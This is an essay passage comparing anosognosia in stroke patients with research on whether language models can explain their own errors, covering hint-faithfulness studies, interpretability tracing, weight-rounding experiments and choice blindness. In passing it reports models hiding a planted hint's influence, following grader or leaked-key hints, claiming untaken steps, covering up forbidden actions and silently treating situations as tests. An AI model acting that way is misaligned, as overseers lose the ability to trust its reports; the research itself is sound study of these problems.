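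*Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Jenkinson and Fotopoulou's review of experiments on the condition, describes four cases from the same work in which awareness improved. Three patients became more aware when they tried to move the arm, and the fourth did when they could also see the result. So some patients can use information about the arm, especially when they get it by trying to move. For most, a lack of information in the left hemisphere can't be the whole explanation.

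*Anosognosia and asomatognosia*, another study of such injections, found that 88% of 62 patients were unaware of their paralysis while the hemisphere that doesn't control language was out of action. This is a far higher rate than most studies find after a stroke, and the patients had no new brain damage. But the drug disables sensation, attention and any checking process in that hemisphere all at once, so the result can't show which of these losses matters.

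Researchers know even less about what information stroke patients lack. In a split-brain experiment, the patient is briefly shown one picture, and the experimenter controls which hemisphere receives it. A paralysed patient lives with the arm for days or weeks and has many chances to discover the paralysis. Neglect can't be the only obstacle, because Mirna still disowned her hand when Feinberg moved it into view.

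Loss of feeling doesn't fully explain why patients are unaware of their paralysis either. In *'Moving' a paralysed hand*, Garbarini, Rabuffetti and colleagues tested a 66-year-old patient, A.B., who had no measurable loss of touch, limb position sense or vision on the left. A.B. scored 29 out of 30 on a general test of mental ability, but still denied a complete paralysis of the left arm. Signals about the arm were evidently reaching A.B.'s brain, even if they didn't make A.B. aware of the paralysis.

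Unawareness can also be selective. *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* summarises a study of 57 patients in which ten were aware of their weakness but not their neglect, and two were aware of their neglect but not their weakness. A break between the right hemisphere and a single interpreter, or the loss of a single detector of discrepancies, would more naturally impair awareness of both. Defenders of either theory could reply that the damage may interrupt some signals and spare others, but they would then need to say which signals, in which patients.

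Marcel's team asked patients how well they could walk in their present state, and some overestimated their ability. When asked how well the examiner could walk in the patient's state, some of the same patients recognised the problem. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou point out that both questions require the same knowledge of the patient's own body. Patients who answer correctly about the examiner must therefore have that knowledge in some form, and this evidence is the hardest for any theory of missing information to explain. It doesn't follow, however, that the knowledge shapes their excuses.

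### Patients who seem to feel the arm move

A patient who says of a paralyzed limb "It's up in the air" may be reporting a movement that feels real rather than making up an explanation. The patient could experience having moved if the brain still predicts the movement after the stroke but no longer compares that prediction with the incoming signals.

Healthy people rely on such predictions too. The magazine The Psychologist describes experiments in which people drew lines while receiving false visual feedback about the position of their hand. They said they had drawn straight lines when their hands had gone off course, and noticed the error only when the discrepancy exceeded about 15 degrees. On this view, anosognosia is an extreme form of a normal tolerance for error.

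The theory requires patients to intend the movement, but some researchers have doubted that they do. Kenneth Heilman proposed that patients with anosognosia form no intention to move the paralysed arm, so they would expect no movement and wouldn't be surprised by its absence. His colleagues found support for this in one patient, who didn't tense his chest muscles when asked to squeeze with his weak hand. People normally tense them on both sides when squeezing with either hand. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou note that this patient could apparently still squeeze a little, so he wasn't completely paralysed. When Anna Berti's team asked another patient with anosognosia to reach with the left arm, a muscle on the left side of the neck did become active.

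Garbarini and colleagues devised a cleverer test for intention. If you draw a straight line with one hand while drawing circles with the other, the line tends to bulge into an oval, because the plan for one hand interferes with the other's movement. The researchers asked three patients with anosognosia to draw vertical lines with the healthy right hand and circles with the paralysed left hand. The patients wore blindfolds, and a tablet computer recorded the right hand for 12 seconds at a time.

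The researchers measured how far each line strayed from the vertical. They compared the result with lines drawn by the right hand alone, and with lines drawn while the person only imagined the left hand making circles:

| Group | Number | Could move the left hand | Lines became oval when the left hand was to draw circles | Lines became oval when the person only imagined the circles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
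| Healthy people | 10 | Yes | Yes (p = 0.001) | No |
| Paralysed, with anosognosia | 3 | No | Yes (p = 0.004) | No |
| Paralysed and aware of it | 5 | No | No (p = 0.9) | No |
| Motor neglect | 2 | Yes, but seldom did | No | No |

People with motor neglect, who have normal strength in an arm but hardly use it, could have drawn the circles, but their lines stayed straight. The lines of the three patients with anosognosia became oval even though these patients could not draw the circles. The effect was significant in each of the three and about as large as in healthy people. When asked to rate how well the left hand had done from 0 to 4, the three patients gave it 3, 4 and 4, although the correct score was 0.

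Three patients is a very small sample, but the finding is hard to explain as lying or as an attempt to please the examiner. Someone who was only claiming to draw circles would have had no reason to bend the lines, and to fake the effect they would have had to know that it happens to people who use both hands. The patients were therefore almost certainly trying to move.

It is less certain that the patients with anosognosia felt the hand move. Garbarini and colleagues recognise that the patients who knew about their paralysis may have drawn straight lines simply because they didn't try to draw circles. In that case, the experiment separates patients who tried from patients who didn't, and a patient could try without feeling the hand move. Garbarini and colleagues also suggest that the aware patients' brains had had time to learn that the hand was paralysed. This seems unlikely to explain the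 difference, because the time since the stroke was similar in both groups (25 to 60 days for the aware patients and 28 to 62 days for the patients with anosognosia).

Some evidence from amputees links the oval lines to a feeling of movement. Amputees who vividly feel a missing hand moving also draw oval lines with the other hand when asked to make circles with the missing one. Those whose arm had been paralysed long before they lost it neither have the feeling nor draw the ovals. But amputees know that the hand is gone, so even a vivid feeling of movement isn't enough to make a person believe the hand is moving. Something else must stop the stroke patients from correcting that impression.

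### When the eyes show a motionless hand

A blindfolded patient has little chance to notice that the left hand is still. In *The role of motor intention in motor awareness* (2008), Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues gave patients a realistic rubber hand to look at, placed where they would take it for their own left hand. They tested four paralysed patients with anosognosia and four without. Sometimes they told the patient to move the hand, sometimes they said an experimenter would move it, and sometimes they led the patient to expect no movement. Then they asked, "Did your left hand move?"

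When the rubber hand stayed still, patients with anosognosia were more likely to say it had moved if they had meant to move it themselves. When they expected the experimenter to move it, they could see that it hadn't moved. Patients without anosognosia didn't claim that a motionless hand had moved in any condition.

This comes close to the kind of test that access requires, with the roles reversed. The hand was still each time. Only the patient's intention changed, and the answers changed with it. The report "I moved it" therefore seems to depend on something real inside the patient, the plan to move, but not on what the arm did.

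Jenkinson and Fotopoulou use the result to argue against Ramachandran's view that patients have lost a general ability to detect discrepancies. If they had, they should also have missed the experimenter's failure to move the hand. The result also counts against neglect as the explanation, because the rubber hand was in the same place throughout and patients could see that it was still.

However, a patient who wanted to hide the paralysis might give the same answers. When the experimenter is supposed to move the hand and it stays still, the failure is the experimenter's, and the patient has nothing to hide. The rubber hand therefore separates illusion from neglect better than it separates illusion from motivated denial. The oval lines help distinguish illusion from motivated denial because they are so difficult to fake.

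Fotopoulou and colleagues' result is striking, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker than they report. They give a probability below 0.001 for the difference between the groups, but their test statistic corresponds to a complete separation of four patients from four others. There are only 70 ways to divide eight people into two groups of four, so even this most extreme outcome has a probability of 1 in 70, or about 0.014, by chance.

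An accurate plan for the movement can't by itself explain anosognosia. In another experiment from Jenkinson and Fotopoulou's review, patients looked at pictures of a two-coloured handle and said where their thumb would go if they grasped it. The researchers checked the answers for the paralysed hand against how patients grasped the handle with the other hand, its mirror image. Both groups, eight patients with anosognosia and ten without, were right about 80% of the time. The patients who knew about their paralysis could represent the movement just as well, but they didn't mistake that representation for a real movement.

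### Confusing the imagined with the real

Patients with anosognosia may be worse at distinguishing what happened from what they only thought about, an ability psychologists call reality monitoring. *The role of reality monitoring in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, by Jenkinson, Edelstyn and colleagues, reports two experiments on this. In one, people read a word such as "pen" and then either saw a drawing of the object or imagined one inside an empty circle. Later they had to remember which they had done. Ten patients with anosognosia did worse than seven paralysed patients without it (p = 0.006) and 20 healthy people.

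The other experiment used actions, such as pointing to the door. People performed an action, imagined it or watched the experimenter do it, and again had to remember which. Three patients with anosognosia did worse than six patients who were aware of their paralysis (p = 0.048), and the aware patients also did worse than healthy people (p = 0.026). With such small groups, the difference between the patients could easily disappear in a larger study. The result with drawings is more convincing. It is also more interesting, because the theory of a faulty movement comparison doesn't apply to drawings.

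Jenkinson and colleagues suggest that patients can't properly check their beliefs about their own condition. This might explain why the former journalist who failed to tie a shoelace later said she had tied it "with both hands". She could have remembered the movement she had planned as one she had carried out. But a patient who answers "It's up in the air" seconds after a request hardly needs memory, so poor reality monitoring would have to combine with something else to explain that answer.

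### Noticing a failure without learning from it

Some patients notice that they have failed. In *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*, Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues (2021) studied 26 patients with a right-hemisphere stroke, 11 of whom had anosognosia. The patients rated from 0 to 10 how well they could do a two-handed task, such as putting on gloves. They then tried it for up to a minute, rated how well they had done, and rated how well they could do it now. Nobody could do any of the tasks, so the correct rating was always 0.

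Before trying the task, the patients with anosognosia gave ratings that were much too high. Afterwards, most of them lowered their ratings, whether the gloves had been on the left or the right of the table. The side affected only their answers to the last question, where their new predictions stayed close to how they thought they had just done if the task had been on the right, but rose again if it had been on the left (p = 0.003).

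Kirsch and colleagues describe this with a formula for how much a person should learn from a failure:

new prediction = old prediction + (rating of the attempt − old prediction) / (1 + ν)

Here ν measures the patient's neglect. Suppose a patient expects to score 8 and then rates the attempt as 2. Without neglect, ν is 0 and the new prediction is 2, so the patient has fully accepted the evidence. If ν is 1, the new prediction is 5, and if ν is 5, it is 7, almost as if the patient had never tried. The formula's predictions didn't differ significantly from the patients' own on either side, but this is a weak test because there were so few patients.

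Many patients, then, notice the evidence of failure, but it has little lasting effect on what they believe. This fits the woman who was convinced of her paralysis for only a moment. It also suggests how an excuse could arise. A patient who has just noticed that the gloves are not on, but still believes that both hands work, needs an explanation, and arthritis or tiredness would provide one. Kirsch and colleagues didn't record excuses, so this link is plausible but untested.

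### Defence, and a failure to check

Weinstein and Kahn thought that patients deny their paralysis because they can't bear it. They asked relatives what the patients had been like before the illness. According to *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia*, patients with anosognosia had used denial to cope more often than other patients had. This is weak support for their view, because relatives who have just watched someone deny a paralysis may remember earlier denials more readily.

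There is some better evidence that feelings matter. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou cite an experiment in which patients with anosognosia responded more slowly to words about paralysis. They also describe a severely affected woman who recovered her awareness suddenly and permanently after watching a video of herself failing to move. Her mood then worsened, and she said that while unaware she had kept hoping she could move.

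If defence produces the excuses, patients do have some access to the cause. They would have to register the paralysis at some level to avoid it, and this would cause the excuse. But the injections make defence unlikely as a general explanation. They produced unawareness in nearly nine out of ten people within a short time, and it would be strange if almost all of them coped with bad news by denying it. The paralysis was also temporary and deliberately caused by their doctors, so they had little reason to deny it.

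Other researchers attribute anosognosia to executive impairment, a weakness in the processes that plan, monitor and correct thought. *The ABCs of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* describes a theory in which patients must appreciate the deficit, form beliefs about it and check those beliefs. A patient who can't feel the arm may still discover the paralysis if the checking works. This would explain why the same loss of feeling leads to anosognosia in one patient and not in another. But it explains only why patients fail to reject a bad excuse, and leaves open why they came up with it. The impairment would also have to be fairly specific, because A.B. scored nearly perfectly on the general test.

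### Claims of success, minor causes and disowned limbs

The best experimental evidence concerns patients' claims to have moved, and it suggests that at least some patients have an illusion of movement. They intend to move, and they report the movement they intended even when they can see a motionless hand. Although they lack effective access to what the arm did, "I moved it" is then closer to an honest mistake than to a confabulated explanation, because they don't believe that anything has failed and so have nothing to explain. This evidence comes from seven patients with anosognosia across the two main experiments. Most of the Bronx patients didn't claim to have moved, so the illusion can't account for anosognosia in general.

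Excuses that cite a minor cause, such as arthritis, probably come from general knowledge or the patient's medical history. Azouvi and Peskine mention that one of Babinski's first patients complained of an old phlebitis, an inflamed vein, while unaware of the paralysis. A patient can mention a complaint like that whenever a doctor asks what is wrong. Calling these excuses confabulations is reasonable, but researchers haven't shown that patients would give the same excuses if something else had stopped the arm. Patients' correct answers to Marcel's question about the examiner also leave open the possibility that some patients know more than their excuses suggest.

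Mrs M.'s answer "I didn't want to" is a slightly different case, because the experiments on intention bear on it. If she was like the patients who drew ovals, she did intend to point at the student, and her answer was a confabulation, wrong about her intention as well as her arm. If she was like Heilman's patient, who seemed not to try, she may have formed no plan to move, and her answer may have been nearly true. Nobody recorded her muscle activity, so either is possible.

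Patients who disown a limb fit the argument least well. In the study of injections, 82% of the patients failed at some point to recognise their own hand, and they always thought it was someone else's. Of the 24 patients in a later group who failed to recognise it, 21% knew that the arm was weak, so not all of them lacked access to the paralysis. Theories of intended movement don't explain why patients think the limb is someone else's either, as Jenkinson and Fotopoulou concede. Planning to raise an arm gives a patient no reason to think that it belongs to a doctor.

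The patient's answer may have two parts. "It's not mine" could be a sincere report that the hand doesn't feel like part of the body, as it was for Olsen's patient, who trusted what she felt over what she saw. "It's yours" also names an owner, which the patient couldn't know from the missing feeling. Patients usually name someone nearby or a family member, which suggests that they are guessing whose hand could plausibly be there. Naming an owner therefore looks like confabulation, even in a patient who knows that the arm is paralysed.

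## Whether language models can report the causes of their own errors

Some causes of a model's errors are in the text it can read. If a coding agent reports that a program works but never ran the tests, it can reread its log and find no test command. Other causes exist only in the computation. When a model gives 308 as the product of 17 and 24, no log shows why the network produced a 3 instead of a 4.

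### What the model can reread

A log can help a model explain an error only if it is still in the model's context. In a long session, the software around a coding agent may replace older commands and results with a summary, which can leave out the step that went wrong. Systems differ more in how long they keep reasoning traces. The system around o3 discarded them between turns. Some other systems keep a trace while the model works through a task with tools, and some also keep it for later turns.

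Without the reasoning trace, a model's answer is often not enough to identify the cause of its error. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints and examined 10,506 cases in which a model chose the hinted answer over the correct one. The answer didn't mention the hint in more than half of these cases. In 11.8% of all the cases, neither the answer nor the reasoning trace mentioned it.

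The gap is extreme for some models. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B, a downloadable OpenAI model, mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers. Young concludes that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. This conclusion seems too strong to me, because an answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't normally list everything that influenced it, and the figures come from a simple keyword search.

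Still, the gap matters for later explanations. Suppose the system drops the trace after the answer, and the user then asks why the model chose B. The context contains the hint but no record of whether the model relied on it. The model can only infer the hint's influence from the conversation, as any other reader could.

### Adding 36 and 59

The best-known evidence about causes inside a model's computation comes from a sum that the model got right. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Researchers looked for patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and followed how these patterns influenced each other and the answer.

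"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes how Claude adds 36 and 59 using parallel paths. One path estimated the sum at about 92. Another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum must end in 5. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school.

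Claude's answer was right, so it had no failure to explain, but its explanation was unfaithful. The researchers found a path that computed the last digit, which roughly matches "I added the ones", but they found nothing like carrying. They suggest that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do sums without such a guide. If so, it learned the two skills separately, and nothing ensured that its explanations would match its method.

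The mismatch would matter more if the answer were wrong. If the rough estimate had come out near 87 instead of 92, combining it with a final digit of 5 would give 85, the same answer a person gets by adding 36 and 59 and forgetting to carry. The explanation "I forgot to carry the one" would then fit the error but describe a step that the network never uses.

This evidence comes from one model and one kind of problem. Addition may be an unusually bad case, because nearly everyone who explains it in writing describes the same method. The researchers also say they can see only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, so they could have missed something.

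The same model's explanations were sometimes faithful. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it was working out the square root of 64, and the researchers found internal activity representing that step. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. This resembles o3's claim to have used a laptop. When the researchers supplied a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from it to produce steps that would lead to that answer. A reader therefore can't tell from the text whether the model took a step it describes or invented it.

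### Planting a hint

Tracing a model's computation is slow, so most researchers use a faster test. They give the model a multiple-choice question, record its answer, and ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The reasoning traces that left out the hint were longer than the others, so a lack of space does not explain the omissions. When further training led models to exploit such hints more often, the models still mentioned them in less than 2% of cases.

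In 2026 Young repeated the experiment with 498 questions and 12 downloadable models, several of which had come out within the previous few months. Hints in words changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also depended on the hint:

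| What the hint claimed | Answers it changed | Traces that acknowledged it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

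These rates are much higher than those from 2025, but they don't show that models have improved that much. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 39% to 74.8% between the two experiments. Young attributes this to more explicit hints, a broader standard for what counts as acknowledgement and possibly an updated version of the model. Comparing models under the same conditions gives better evidence of progress. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale beat the older DeepSeek-R1 by 15 percentage points, and Qwen3.5-27B beat the older QwQ-32B by 12. Model size made little difference.

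The results also depend heavily on the scoring method. The figures above come from another language model, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Young's alternative method accepted any trace with certain key phrases and sent only the rest to judges. It gave 82.6% overall, and 97.3% instead of 53.9% for the professor hint. Evidently, models often mention the professor without saying they are following the professor's opinion.

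Some of the switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that even removing a comma can change a model's answer. In Young's experiment, merely reordering the options moved 186 answers to the target. If about as many of the 650 switches in the first row were unrelated to the hint, the models acknowledged about half of the switches it caused, rather than 35.5%. That rate would still be the lowest or close to it.

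A high score on such a test doesn't show that a model monitors its own computation, because the hint is in the context and the model can mention it without any such monitoring. The test also counts only the cases in which the hint changed the answer, so a model that cited every hint it saw as a cause of its answer would score 100%, even if most of the hints had no effect. Low scores are more informative, because they show that a fluent account of the reasoning can leave out what changed the answer.

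*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) defends traces that don't mention the hint. Its statistical analysis found that some of the hint's influence on the answer still passes through these traces. For example, a trace might dwell on the merits of the hinted option without explaining why. Models also mentioned the professor much more often when they had several attempts. These are good reasons not to dismiss the trace as irrelevant to the answer. But a user who reads a one-sided argument for option B still won't learn that a hint led to it.

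Traces may also become less useful as evidence about errors if models do more of their work outside them. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the traces of GPT-6 Astra are harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

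### What would have changed the answer

People who know why they made a decision can often say what would have changed it. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can do the same. Suppose a model judges that a 60-year-old man with a blood pressure of 135 has a high risk of heart disease, and a doctor asks what change would make the risk low. The model might answer that a blood pressure of 110 would. The researchers can check this answer by describing the same patient, with a blood pressure of 110, to the same model in a new conversation.

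The researchers tested seven models on three sets of invented cases. They had collected each model's answers to all the cases in a set, so they knew the smallest change to a case that would alter the model's answer. When they asked for any change that would do this, the models nearly always named one that worked, but it was usually far larger than necessary. When they asked for the smallest change, the models usually named one too small to alter the answer.

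The models' success with large changes doesn't require self-knowledge, since anyone could guess that a much younger patient with much lower blood pressure would count as low risk. Small changes are a better test, and the models failed it. They could have worked through a few altered versions of the patient in their reasoning and predicted their own answers, but the researchers saw no sign of this in the traces, and telling the models to do it barely helped.

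However, exactly where a decision would change is harder to know than its main cause. Somebody who turned down a flat because of the rent may not know what rent they would have accepted. A model could therefore fail this test and still be right that blood pressure mattered most. The results do cast doubt on more specific claims, such as "I would have caught the bug if the file had been shorter."

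### Whether the stated reasons are enough

*What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) tests whether the reasons a model gives are sufficient for its answer. Suppose a model predicts heart disease and explains that the patient is over 60 and has chest pain. The researchers then ask the same model to describe other patients who fit this explanation and make a prediction for each. If it predicts heart disease for only six out of ten, age and chest pain can't have been the whole reason.

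The result depends on which other patients the test includes. If nearly all the patients in one hospital who are over 60 and have chest pain also smoke, the explanation may be sufficient there but not elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues prove more generally that an explanation that doesn't completely fix the answer can be sufficient for one range of inputs and insufficient for another. They therefore let the model write the alternatives. It can fill in whatever details it would normally assume, which should make its explanations look better.

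The explanations were still generally insufficient. Nguyen and colleagues stress in their conference slides that larger and more accurate models did little better. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) found a related problem by asking models to name the three factors that had mattered most and then altering the inputs. The named factors had some connection with what influenced the answers, but they were not reliably the three strongest influences.

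An explanation can be insufficient without being a confabulation. "I missed the train because I overslept" is true even though it leaves out the fact that the trains run only once an hour. Nearly all short explanations are incomplete in this way. The results show that users can't treat the reasons a model gives as the rule it followed, but those reasons may still be part of the cause.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that they could predict from the model's internal values which explanations would score best and worst. The model therefore contains some information about how good its explanations are. A separate program made the predictions, though, so they don't show that the model itself can use this information.

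### Better than a stranger's explanation

So far, the evidence is mostly against the idea that language models can report the causes of their own errors. The best evidence for it comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which shares two researchers with the study on decision boundaries. Mayne, Kang and colleagues wanted a test that doesn't depend on misleading the model, because planted hints fool newer models less often. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

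They gave 18 models descriptions of patients, employees, bank customers and so on, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement with an explanation. Another model, the predictor, then had to guess how the first model would judge a similar case that differed in one or two respects. It guessed once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it. The researchers repeated this for 7,000 pairs of cases and five predictors, and measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

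gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the percentage by which an explanation reduces the predictor's error rate. If a predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The explanations of all 18 models helped, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%.

This doesn't yet show that the models have access to their reasons. Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whoever wrote it. On Sarkar's view, an outsider's explanation should help just as much. So the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of another company or family that had given the same answer:

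| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's | Difference (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

The models' own explanations were better than another model's in all five families, by more than chance would explain, even when the other model was stronger. This is evidence that self-explanations contain something an outsider couldn't supply. But the advantage is small, since another model's explanation produced between 88% and 95% of the gain. Most of what makes these explanations useful therefore seems to be general knowledge about subjects such as heart disease and salaries.

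The source of the advantage is also uncertain. Most of the models could draw on their reasoning traces, which would count as reading a record. The Gemma models, which don't write traces, had the smallest advantage. Mayne, Kang and colleagues take the advantage as a sign of introspection, but it could also reflect general self-knowledge from training, such as knowing that the model tends to weigh age heavily. They also varied whether the model gave its answer or its explanation first. An explanation given first can help produce the answer, so it may be faithful without the model examining how it reached the answer.

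Some explanations made prediction worse. About 6% to 15% were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and cited a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle can't have decided both cases, and the sex of the victims is the most likely explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

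Moral dilemmas had the lowest gain of the seven subjects, at 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. That is discouraging for excuses, which are closer to justifying a moral choice than to explaining a diagnosis. The study didn't test explanations of errors, though, and a model that explains an ordinary judgement fairly well might still do badly when a user tells it that it was wrong. The study suggests that models probably have some information about their own decisions, but only a little, and a user could get most of it elsewhere.

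### Rounded weights

When researchers ask a model to explain a judgement, they cannot be sure of the true cause. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, avoided this problem by deliberately damaging the models. A network's weights, the numerical settings it learned in training, usually take up 16 bits each. Companies often round them to 8 or 4 bits to save memory. At 4 bits, a weight has only 16 possible levels, which can noticeably degrade the model's output.

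The researchers rounded the weights of four models that had 8 to 32 billion weights each. They then asked each model whether anything was abnormal, whether its weights had been rounded, and how many bits each weight had, using 240 wordings. The models couldn't tell. Those with 8-bit weights answered much like the originals. Some 4-bit models reported rounding more often, but others didn't, and the answers varied so much with the rounding method that the researchers attribute the differences to general deterioration rather than awareness.

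Patients with anosognosia sometimes recover awareness when they see themselves on video, as one severely affected woman did. Izawa and colleagues tried the equivalent by showing the models their own text, but it made no consistent difference. The comparison is a little unfair because a video clearly shows a motionless arm, whereas rounding leaves almost no visible trace in the text. A program trained to identify whether the models' writing came from a 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit version was right just under 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

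However, a simple classifier that read the network's internal values could identify the number of bits almost perfectly after the first rounded layer, and it remained more than 80% accurate through the remaining layers. So the network contained the evidence while it was answering, but its answers didn't reflect that evidence. This resembles the case of the patient A.B., whose brain evidently received signals from the left arm but who still denied that the arm was paralysed.

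Next, the researchers trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights attached to all three versions of a model. The prompts were identical for every version, so the adapter could learn the right answers only from differences in the internal values. With it, the models soon named the number of bits correctly every time. By the standard of the test with a hundred identical errors, these models now had access, because their reports varied with the cause while the text stayed the same.

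However, this access was very narrow. When the researchers used a rounding method absent from the adapter's training, all the 8-bit models reported 16 bits. Accuracy also dropped steeply when only the number of weights rounded together changed. Training on two methods didn't help with a third. The adapter had learned to label a few particular patterns correctly, but apparently not what rounding is. The trained models also tended to say yes when asked whether anything was abnormal, even when nothing was.

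This is the clearest evidence that a model can contain information about its own condition without being able to report it. It doesn't quite test how models excuse their errors, because nobody asked them about a mistake. Rounding the weights to 8 bits also does little harm, so there may have been little to notice. Ordinary training gives a model no reason to learn how its weights are stored and no chance to compare different versions of itself. Izawa and colleagues likewise suspect that models, unlike patients, never had a monitoring system to lose.

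### Finding the cause without taking the model's word

Training can improve models' explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues cite several studies in which further training made models report internal information more accurately. But this training requires correct answers, which Izawa and colleagues had because they had done the rounding themselves. Nobody knows the cause of most errors, and a developer who rewards explanations that merely sound right will get more of them. The adapter also shows that a model can report perfectly on the causes it was trained on and fail on a new one.

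Another way is to read the network's activity directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool built from two copies of a language model. One copy describes a snapshot of the internal values in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the values from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the snapshot.

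Anthropic used the tool when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The tool revealed cases in which Claude's internal activity represented the situation as a test, though Claude had not written that it was one. The researchers checked these findings with other methods. If a user had asked Claude to explain its behaviour in those cases, Claude might not have mentioned the most important influence on that behaviour.

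*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reasonably objects that training rewards these descriptions for helping to rebuild the internal values, not for explaining how those values led to the answer. In the sum that came out as 85, a description such as "addition, carrying, about 87" might help with the reconstruction even if carrying played no part. The copy that writes the description is also a language model and can draw on the same human explanations, so it could produce a plausible story for the same reasons Claude did.

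Anthropic is nevertheless pursuing tools of this kind. Lindsey says his team once sought a complete account of how networks work but now prioritizes research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models have misbehaved, including by trying to cover up forbidden actions, and investigating such cases often requires knowing what was happening inside the model when it acted. Lindsey also considers these tools more urgent now that written reasoning may reveal less of what models do.

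Other tools read out single concepts instead of writing sentences. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved method for finding the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. They present the work as preliminary, but in their tests the method found intermediate results more reliably than earlier versions did. After an arithmetic error, an incorrect intermediate result would show an investigator where the calculation went wrong.

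Any such reading is a hypothesis about the cause until someone changes the activity and checks whether the answer changes. Anthropic researchers did this with a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced activity representing Texas with activity representing California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If they suspected that a low estimate had produced 85, they could raise the estimate and see whether the answer became 95. In 2025, working out what happened inside the model took a few hours for a prompt of a few dozen words, and a coding agent's session can run to many thousands of words.

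## Experiments that swap or plant an answer, in people and in models

An explanation is much easier to check if the experimenter has arranged the cause. Gazzaniga did this with split-brain patients, and psychologists can do it with healthy people too. In Nisbett and Wilson's stockings study, shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the identical pair on the far left, but none mentioned position.

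We can't tell from the study which shoppers were wrong, because some would have picked the pair on the right anyway. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2005 experiment on choice blindness, the failure to notice that somebody has swapped one's choice for another. People chose between photographs of two faces. The experimenters then secretly swapped the photographs and asked people to explain their choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made.

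People without brain damage notice swapped answers more often when they care about the opinion, but they still miss many. When experimenters reversed people's answers to moral questions, people caught 33% to 50% of the reversals and often defended the opposite of what they had said. Some swaps also affected later decisions. When people were led to believe they had chosen a face they had rejected, the false choice carried over into their next choices, and reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote.

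### Fifty people and two hundred swaps

Wu repeated the experiment with the kind of judgement that companies collect to train language models. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 pairs of chatbot replies and chose the better one in each pair. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the reply they had rejected on the next page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice. The page didn't show the other reply, so they had to rely on memory to notice the swap.

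The 50 participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of them noticed none. One pair of replies answered the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose the reply that explained how people had come to associate the planet Venus with the Devil. The next page swapped in the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky "aside from the moon and the sun". The participant praised this reply for its "specific and accurate information" and cited the sentence about brightness. That sentence can't have been a reason for the choice, because the chosen reply didn't contain it.

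This is a clear confabulation, but most of the justifications were less clear. Language models sorted them by what they drew on, and Wu describes a manual check of the results:

| What the justification drew on | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person pointed out the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| The reply the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
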